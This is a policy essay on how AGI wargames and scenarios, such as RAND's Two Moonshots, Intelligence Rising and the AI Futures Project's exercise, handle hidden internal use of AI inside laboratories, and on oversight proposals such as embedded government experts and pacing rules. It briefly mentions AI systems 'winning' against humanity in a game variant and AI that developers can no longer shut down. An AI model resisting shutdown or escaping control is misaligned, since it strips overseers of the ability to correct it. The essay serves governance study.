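AI laboratories struggle to keep secrets. Their staff change employers and talk to journalists, and thousands have signed open letters. The *Wall Street Journal* found out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased model. The companies also sell to the Pentagon, and their chief executives talk to the White House. If a frontier laboratory built something extraordinary, someone in Washington would probably hear about it within a year.

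This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which AGI takes the American government completely by surprise. It is less comforting for allies, who have fewer contacts in the companies and no power over them. Australia, for example, learned of a breach of its own portal from an email, even though it belongs to the same intelligence-sharing alliance as the United States.

Leaks also tend to reveal conclusions and scandals. The report about GPT-6.1 Astra came after OpenAI had made its decision, too late for officials to influence it. The White House can learn from a leak that a model exists without learning how long staff have used it, how much it speeds up their work or whether the safety team trusts it. Officials can ask the company, but they need to know enough to ask and to check the answer. Of the American laws in force at the end of November 2026, SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies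 to report regularly on internal use, but they report to California's emergency-services office, not the White House.

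## Would adding the laboratory change what governments decide?

Most of the rules for informing officials about a new model apply when a company releases it or reports an incident, so a company could use a powerful system for months before federal officials understood what it had. That delay is a problem for officials, but RAND and CNAS lose nothing by starting their scenarios with AGI's arrival if a government should then do the same things whatever the company did beforehand.

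The argument that they do lose something has three premises:

1. The outcomes that defence scenarios vary, such as which country leads and whether people keep control of AI, depend partly on events inside a few companies.
2. Those events can move faster than a government can observe them and decide what to do.
3. A scenario that leaves out such a cause hides decisions that a government has to make early.

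The word "partly" makes the first premise easy to accept. The outcomes also depend partly on rainfall in Taiwan, because chip factories use a lot of water, but not every scenario needs to cover rainfall. The argument works only if the laboratory is load-bearing in Dewar's sense and affects what officials *should do* as well as what happens to them.

### Do companies determine the outcome?

CNAS's objection to the first premise is that possessing AGI doesn't confer power until a state turns it into wealth or weapons. Another objection concerns nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on whether a fast race to AGI is more dangerous than a slow one. In it, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that either kind of race could overturn nuclear deterrence. He thinks AGI would give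 no state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep critical systems off networks. If he is right, a country with an enormous lead in AI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, however it got that lead.

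This is a strong argument against the most dramatic stories of conquest. However, Fearon's main worry is that AGI will help individuals and small groups to build weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself. Companies directly influence that danger because they decide who gets a model, what to train it to refuse and how well to guard it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A government might attack because it fears its rival is about to disarm it. If Beijing found out that an American company had hidden a system for months, it would have reason to fear that something more dangerous was still hidden.

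The economic version of the objection comes from RAND itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies to find out when an early lead in AGI lasts. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, adoption and hardware. These gaps affect one another because better AI gets used more widely, wider use teaches developers how to improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some cases the follower catches up as technology spreads, while in others even a modest lead grows into lasting dominance.

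In the model, an intelligence explosion is sufficient for that dominance but not necessary. Learning from use and reinvesting profits can also produce it, even if AI systems don't improve themselves. One country could therefore pull permanently ahead without any dramatic development inside a laboratory, which counts against a strong version of the first premise.

But Sytsma also finds that the right response depends on the cause of the lead. A follower can delay or avoid dominance that builds up through use and investment, especially if it acts while the gap is small, but its efforts generally have little effect once an intelligence explosion is under way. China could trail by the same distance because American firms use AI more widely or because AI is doing the research at a single American company. Beijing has time and several options in the first case but may have neither in the second,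 when Washington should expect it to be more desperate. American officials can't prepare for that difference using a scenario that gives only the size of the lead.

Sytsma's idealised model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, that countries can deploy it reliably and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. The laboratory probably matters most to the danger of misuse or loss of control, which the model excludes, so the model is likely to understate the case for including the laboratory.

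### Can companies outrun the government?

RAND largely accepts the second premise. Girven describes its exercises as exploring how officials might respond "when AI development outpaces familiar policy options and governance". *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) goes further, arguing that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, partly because private firms do most frontier research and partly because technical progress is faster than policymaking and regulation.

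The best reason to doubt that adding the laboratory would change what governments decide is that the research loop may not be very fast. If AI speeds up progress only slightly, a government that learns of a system four months late has missed little more than four months of ordinary progress and can probably catch up. The evidence from 2026 doesn't rule this out. But a scenario set should include dangerous futures that may not happen, so the possibility of a fast loop justifies including one in at least one scenario, though not in all of them.

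A government could also avoid the problem by running the project itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that workshop participants saw a 34% chance of a government-run project producing the first system to speed up AI research tenfold, if that system is American. Officials in charge of a project would have much less to detect, though they could still misunderstand what their contractors told them.

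Foreign laboratories are harder to observe, which gives people who defend leaving laboratories out of scenarios one of their better arguments. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's Geopolitics of AGI newsletter, criticises mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed doctrine under which each superpower would threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects if they came too close to superintelligence. The essay objects that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If that is right, players given a detailed account of a Chinese laboratory learn things that a real President would never know.

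Exercise designers can decide what is happening in a foreign laboratory and keep it from the players. But American officials can visit an American laboratory, question its staff and require it to keep records. A designer who hides both laboratories equally has, perhaps without noticing, made a choice about domestic policy.

### Which decisions have to come early?

A defender of RAND's format might say that an exercise about the day after AGI leaves earlier decisions to other exercises rather than hiding them, just as a hospital rehearses for a train crash without studying railway signals.

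Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, support this view with historical examples. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Nobody can know exactly how AI will develop either, so Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to change their plans when events force them to.

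But Chorev and Predd also point out that officials could foresee many of the forces behind those crises and mostly failed to plan for the hardest versions. They expect that some steps that seem unnecessary today will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. Their own example shows the danger of starting late. Rehearsing for 12 September 2001 would have taught officials a good deal about responding to terrorism, but it wouldn't have strengthened cockpit doors before the attacks of the 11th.

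The equivalent of a cockpit door is anything a government can't create once the crisis has begun. It can't read logs that a company never kept. It can send inspectors into a laboratory at short notice, but they will struggle if they have never seen one. Congress may take months to give officials new powers. Planners who discover these gaps only on the day after AGI in a scenario can record them as lessons, but a real government would have to respond without the logs, experienced inspectors or legal powers.

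One way to find such problems is to put a policy into a story and see whether it works. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The Project thinks many AGI policies fail this test, so it planned to publish its own advice to the American government together with a scenario.

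A government could require its experts to test every frontier model before its public release. This rule works well in a story where the company announces AGI and releases it a month later. If the story has staff using the system for six months first, the experts test it only after it has written much of its successor. A planner who had worked only with the first story would think the rule was adequate.

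The method's weakness is that the writer decides how much goes wrong, and so can make almost any policy fail. The method is most useful when the difficulty comes from something that has already happened, such as companies using models for months before releasing them.

### The case for starting with AGI's arrival

There are still good reasons to stipulate AGI, and the best ones have nothing to do with ignorance of how laboratories work.

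An exercise is partly an experiment on its players. If every group faces the same facts, differences between their recommendations come from the people. If the laboratory's history also varies, the designers need many more runs to tell whether the players or the history caused a difference. Splitting the six runs of Two Moonshots between two versions would leave three of each. An extra turn would also take time from the discussion the exercise is meant to produce.

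Scenarios also need to be useful to a client, which is partly why Pavel and colleagues chose an axis that policy can change. A government can restrict chip exports, but it doesn't pick a company's chief scientist or run its research meetings, so a scenario about those meetings might inform officials without helping them prepare.

That reason is partly sound, but it understates the American government's influence over laboratories. In June 2026 the government barred even some of Anthropic's own staff from using two models. Government also isn't the only client. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it studies strategies that "government and private sector decisionmakers" could adopt. And planners often vary conditions that no client controls, because a plan has to work when those conditions change. The Canadian scenarios, for example, vary the pace of AI progress.

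Details about companies also go out of date. A scenario written in January 2026 could reasonably have included Anthropic's pledge to pause, but the pledge was gone by the end of February. Exact figures are just as risky, as Dean's forecast of customers' share of compute shows. An official who reads that a committee voted 6–4 may also overestimate how well anyone understands such decisions.

This is a good reason not to use *AI 2027* as a briefing for officials. It is a weaker reason not to include a single line stating whether staff have used the system for a few weeks, a few months or a year, because those ranges will still make sense when the companies, models and executives have changed.

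The most developed defence is a strategy that tries not to depend on how AGI arrives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that states will race recklessly because they believe the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, even if those weapons improved rapidly.

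Rideout aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for leaders once it exists. Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that it is not a plan to win the race or slow it down. If forecasters are wrong about the research loop, a country that followed Rideout would still have sturdier infrastructure and better defences. Few policies based on *AI 2027* would be as useful if its central prediction failed.

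Rideout is probably the best answer to a planner who asks how to prepare for a hostile state with AGI, but it is a less complete answer to loss of control. Protecting a datacentre from sabotage helps if the threat comes from Beijing, but it could also make it harder to shut down a system that its own developers no longer trust. The strategy's timing also depends on what happens inside the laboratory. A programme to counter an enemy's new weapons has to keep up with those weapons, and it would need to move much faster if AI were improving at three times its former pace. The strategy's direction may therefore be right however AI develops, but officials would still need to know the pace to decide how much to spend and how soon.

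These arguments justify leaving the laboratory out of an exercise on responding to a pandemic, restoring a power grid or deterring China, but not when the decision is about the company itself, as it is in the second turn of Two Moonshots.

### Exercises with a seat for the laboratory

Some exercises already let players run an AI company. *Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, describes a game of the same name that began in 2018 as a free-form role-play. Players took the parts of powerful actors and could do almost anything. Each turn represented two years, and play continued until one of them built "radically transformative AI".

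The designers later gave the game firmer rules. The structured version usually has two teams playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. The laboratory's research priorities are therefore "varied" by the grades used earlier for the defence sets.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen. They reported that companies usually ended up racing one another and tended to emphasise safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. In the games, government policy was slow and mostly reactive. States and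 the public were constantly catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI, unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating it.

Other findings support the defence analysts more, because players who controlled the companies still produced a story largely about states. Companies generally sided with their own countries, which often left the world in two blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Companies and states rarely cooperated unless a government imposed it through nationalisation or a public-private partnership. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so no laboratory had it alone.

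The AI Futures Project's exercise follows the pace of *AI 2027* more closely. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes playing the AI system. He began by rolling dice. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the system he played became more capable with each round. Its growing abilities included training even more powerful systems. Adler noticed that a human in this role can't come up with the plans that a superintelligence would.

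Other players in the exercise represent the American and Chinese governments, the frontier laboratories, Europe and the safety community. In one variant, an unusually capable and worried American government leads an international pause, and humanity won easily when this was played once. In another, the Chinese government is unusually capable and worried instead, and the AIs won easily. Two runs are weak evidence, but changing which government was capable and worried was enough to produce opposite endings, even though the laboratories behaved much as people expect them to.

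RAND has also studied companies. Cibralic and colleagues observed five RAND exercises, conducted interviews and reviewed the literature for their report on business and civil society. They conclude that the companies building and deploying AI are closest to the source of the risks. They want frontier developers to have a separate risk function, a formal way to raise concerns with senior people and a written case for why a system is safe. Investors, insurers and large customers could reward companies that do this.

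A risk team with a formal route to the company's leaders might have changed the story in Two Moonshots, because someone would have had the job of telling them about the system. But that advice draws on a mix of evidence, so it is hard to tell what the exercises contributed to it.

| Exercise | Who plays | Scale | Period covered by a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | States and technology companies | 43 games studied | Two years in the early version |
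| AI Futures Project's exercise | Governments, laboratories, the safety community and the AI | More than 200 people | A few months |
| RAND's business and civil society work | Concerns companies and civil society | Five exercises | Not published in the summary |
| Two Moonshots | The President's senior advisers | Six runs | Not published in the summary |

The figure of more than 200 people comes from a listing by SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. It counts players, who included experts and policymakers, rather than runs.

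The length of a turn limits what a game can show. If a turn lasts two years, a company that hides a system for four months does so for only a sixth of a turn, and the other players may never notice. If turns last a few months, the secret lasts a whole turn, and governments have to act without knowing about it.

None of these games can show what a real chief executive would do. University courses, think tanks, training programmes and student societies arranged most of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, and AI companies arranged only four. The facilitators also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the study. If they believed that companies neglect safety, they might have run the games in a way that produced that result. Three people's memories of 43 games are also much weaker evidence than 43 independent tests.

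Games are better for finding decisions that nobody had thought about. Players who have to allocate a laboratory's research soon discover that they can do it in secret, and the government players realize they never asked about it.

### Two Moonshots with an earlier turn

The version below is this report's, not RAND's. It keeps both of RAND's turns and adds one before them to test how much the laboratory's history would affect what governments decide.

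The added turn begins four months before an American company contacts Washington, when its staff start using a system that can do their jobs. The chief executive tells nobody outside. Over the following months the company shifts compute from customers to copies of the system, raising the share used by internal AI workers from 5% to 25%, and the copies take over most of the research. The company's AI progress runs three times as fast as before, so it makes a year's worth of progress in four months. If the length of tasks its systems can handle, which is METR's measure of ability, used to double every four months, it has now doubled three times, and the newest system can handle tasks eight times as long as the original could.

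The players are still the President's advisers, and they know none of this. They get a routine briefing with two small clues: the company has tightened customers' usage limits and postponed a product. They can ask about these or move on.

The original turns follow. The players learn of China's crash programme, and then the company asks for support as before, but its request now includes a history of the four months.

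Predd and colleagues report the decisions that players of the original game discussed. The table lists eight of them, with this report's judgement of how the added turn affects each one.

| Original decision | Effect of the earlier turn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to loosen energy regulation | Same | New power supplies take a long time in either version |
| Whether to build expertise on frontier AI in government | Same | Officials lack it in both versions |
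| Whether to bypass normal procedures | Same | Time is short in both versions |
| Whether to seek an understanding with Beijing | Same, but harder to carry out | Beijing may not believe that Washington didn't know |
| Whether to help American companies reach AGI before China | Too late | One of them reached it before the players started discussing China |
| How to check the company's claim | Partly too late | The system has already helped to build a better one, which also needs checking |
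| Whether being first gives a lasting advantage | Partly too late | The company has been using the advantage for four months |
| Whether to give the company sensitive or classified data | Still open, but riskier | Nobody outside has examined what would be reading the data |

Adding the laboratory would leave half of the decisions unchanged. Most of those that would change are about the company, and they include the players' most natural response to the news from China, which was to speed up the American side.

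New decisions also appear:

- Should the company stop using its newest system until outsiders have examined it?
- Who has to approve the next training run?
- Should officials assume that a foreign intelligence service has already stolen the system?
- Should they ask every other frontier laboratory whether it has a similar secret?
- Should they punish the company for its silence? Punishment might deter others from hiding a system, or it might deter them from ever admitting to one.

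The added turn also means that China's programme could be a response to the American system, if Chinese spies had found out about that system in its first weeks. In the original, the players naturally treat the programme as Beijing's opening move. If it were a response, Washington would be preparing to retaliate for a race that one of its own companies had started, and an offer to Beijing might be more useful than another round of investment. A facilitator could include the spying in some runs and leave it out of others.

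Much depends on how long the company keeps the model secret. If it had waited only two weeks, a threefold speed-up would have hidden six weeks of progress, the successor would hardly have existed, and most entries in the table would change back to "same". The example uses four months because companies have held models for about that long before release, though as far as anyone knows, none of those models was like this one.

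A simple calculation shows when the hidden history matters. Suppose officials can either support the company immediately or inspect it first, and the outcomes have the following values on an invented scale.

| | The system is new | The company hid it for months |
|---|---|---|
| Support at once | 10 | −20 |
| Inspect first | 8 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability that the company hid the system, supporting the company at once has an expected value of 10 − 30*p*, and inspecting first has an expected value of 8 − 2*p*. Inspecting first is better when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. A scenario in which nobody can raise the possibility of a hidden period effectively sets *p* at zero, so its players will learn to support the company at once.

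The numbers also support RAND in one respect. Inspecting first gives a decent result in both columns, so a government could adopt it as a standing rule without knowing the history. A good "day after" exercise might produce that rule, since players of the original already wanted credible technical verification. But they would be checking whether the company's claim was true, and the added turn gives them a reason to ask how long it has been true.

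Groups that saw the earlier turn might still recommend the same things as groups that didn't, which would be good evidence for leaving it out.

### Proposals that start with the laboratory

In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published proposals that treat automated AI research as the problem to manage. They start from the July letter by laboratory staff on "pacing" such research. IFP found decent evidence that companies are automating more of their research, and weaker evidence on how dangerous this is and whether pacing would help. It still thought the risks were serious enough for governments to prepare.

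The letter never defined pacing, so IFP proposed defining it as an "if-then" rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and compute to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making further automation safer, or preparing society for more capable AI.

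In the example above, moving the 20 percentage points of compute back to customers would cut the company's internal AI workforce by four-fifths and give customers two-thirds more compute. The company would stay in business, and the public would get more use out of existing models. IFP therefore thinks that pacing need not slow innovation overall, and that AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

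The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas, and several address the variables that defence scenarios tend to leave out.

| Laboratory variable | What IFP proposes |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Thresholds for dangerous activities, with responses planned in advance |
| Internal deployment | Companies publish how their internal models compare with their public ones |
| Compute allocation | Companies publish how they divide their compute, and move some of it if they cross a threshold |
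| Small deciding groups | Stronger protection for whistleblowers, and published rules for how models should behave |
| Detection lag | Government experts work inside the companies |

The experts would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IFP wants it to have 184 staff, a budget of at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. Its staff inside the companies would follow major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk.

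Placing a CAISI employee inside the company is the proposal most likely to have changed the rewritten Two Moonshots. IFP wants companies to publish their figures on automated research voluntarily, but a chief executive who was keeping the system secret wouldn't have published them. A CAISI employee in the building might well have noticed that most of the research staff were working with a new AI system. Even then, the company would have had to let that employee see the system, and officials in Washington would have had to listen.

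IFP doesn't claim that automated research already justifies pacing, and it leaves CAISI to develop the thresholds with companies and outside experts. That postpones the hardest part, because a threshold set too low would hold back useful research and one set too high would be crossed too late to help. IFP thinks the main benefit of writing the guidelines would come from government and industry planning together for the "day after" AI capabilities explode. RAND's exercises prepare for a similar situation, but IFP's version would need the companies to take part.

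IFP also chose policies that would have few drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if automated research proved harmless, which is close to the reasoning behind Rideout. Unlike Frelinger and Mueller, who don't offer a way to win the race, IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment so that America's lead gives it more time to manage the risks.

Diplomacy also needs preparation time. Some players in Two Moonshots wanted an understanding with Beijing, and if it covered the pace of AI research, each side would need to check that the other was complying. IFP says that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down datacentres. It therefore proposes a consortium of CAISI and industry to develop better verification methods, including a datacentre built so that outsiders can check what it is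 doing. It also wants Washington to prepare such measures with China through their existing dialogue on AI. Officials in the second turn of Two Moonshots could decide to seek an agreement immediately, but the equipment to verify it would need to be in development already.
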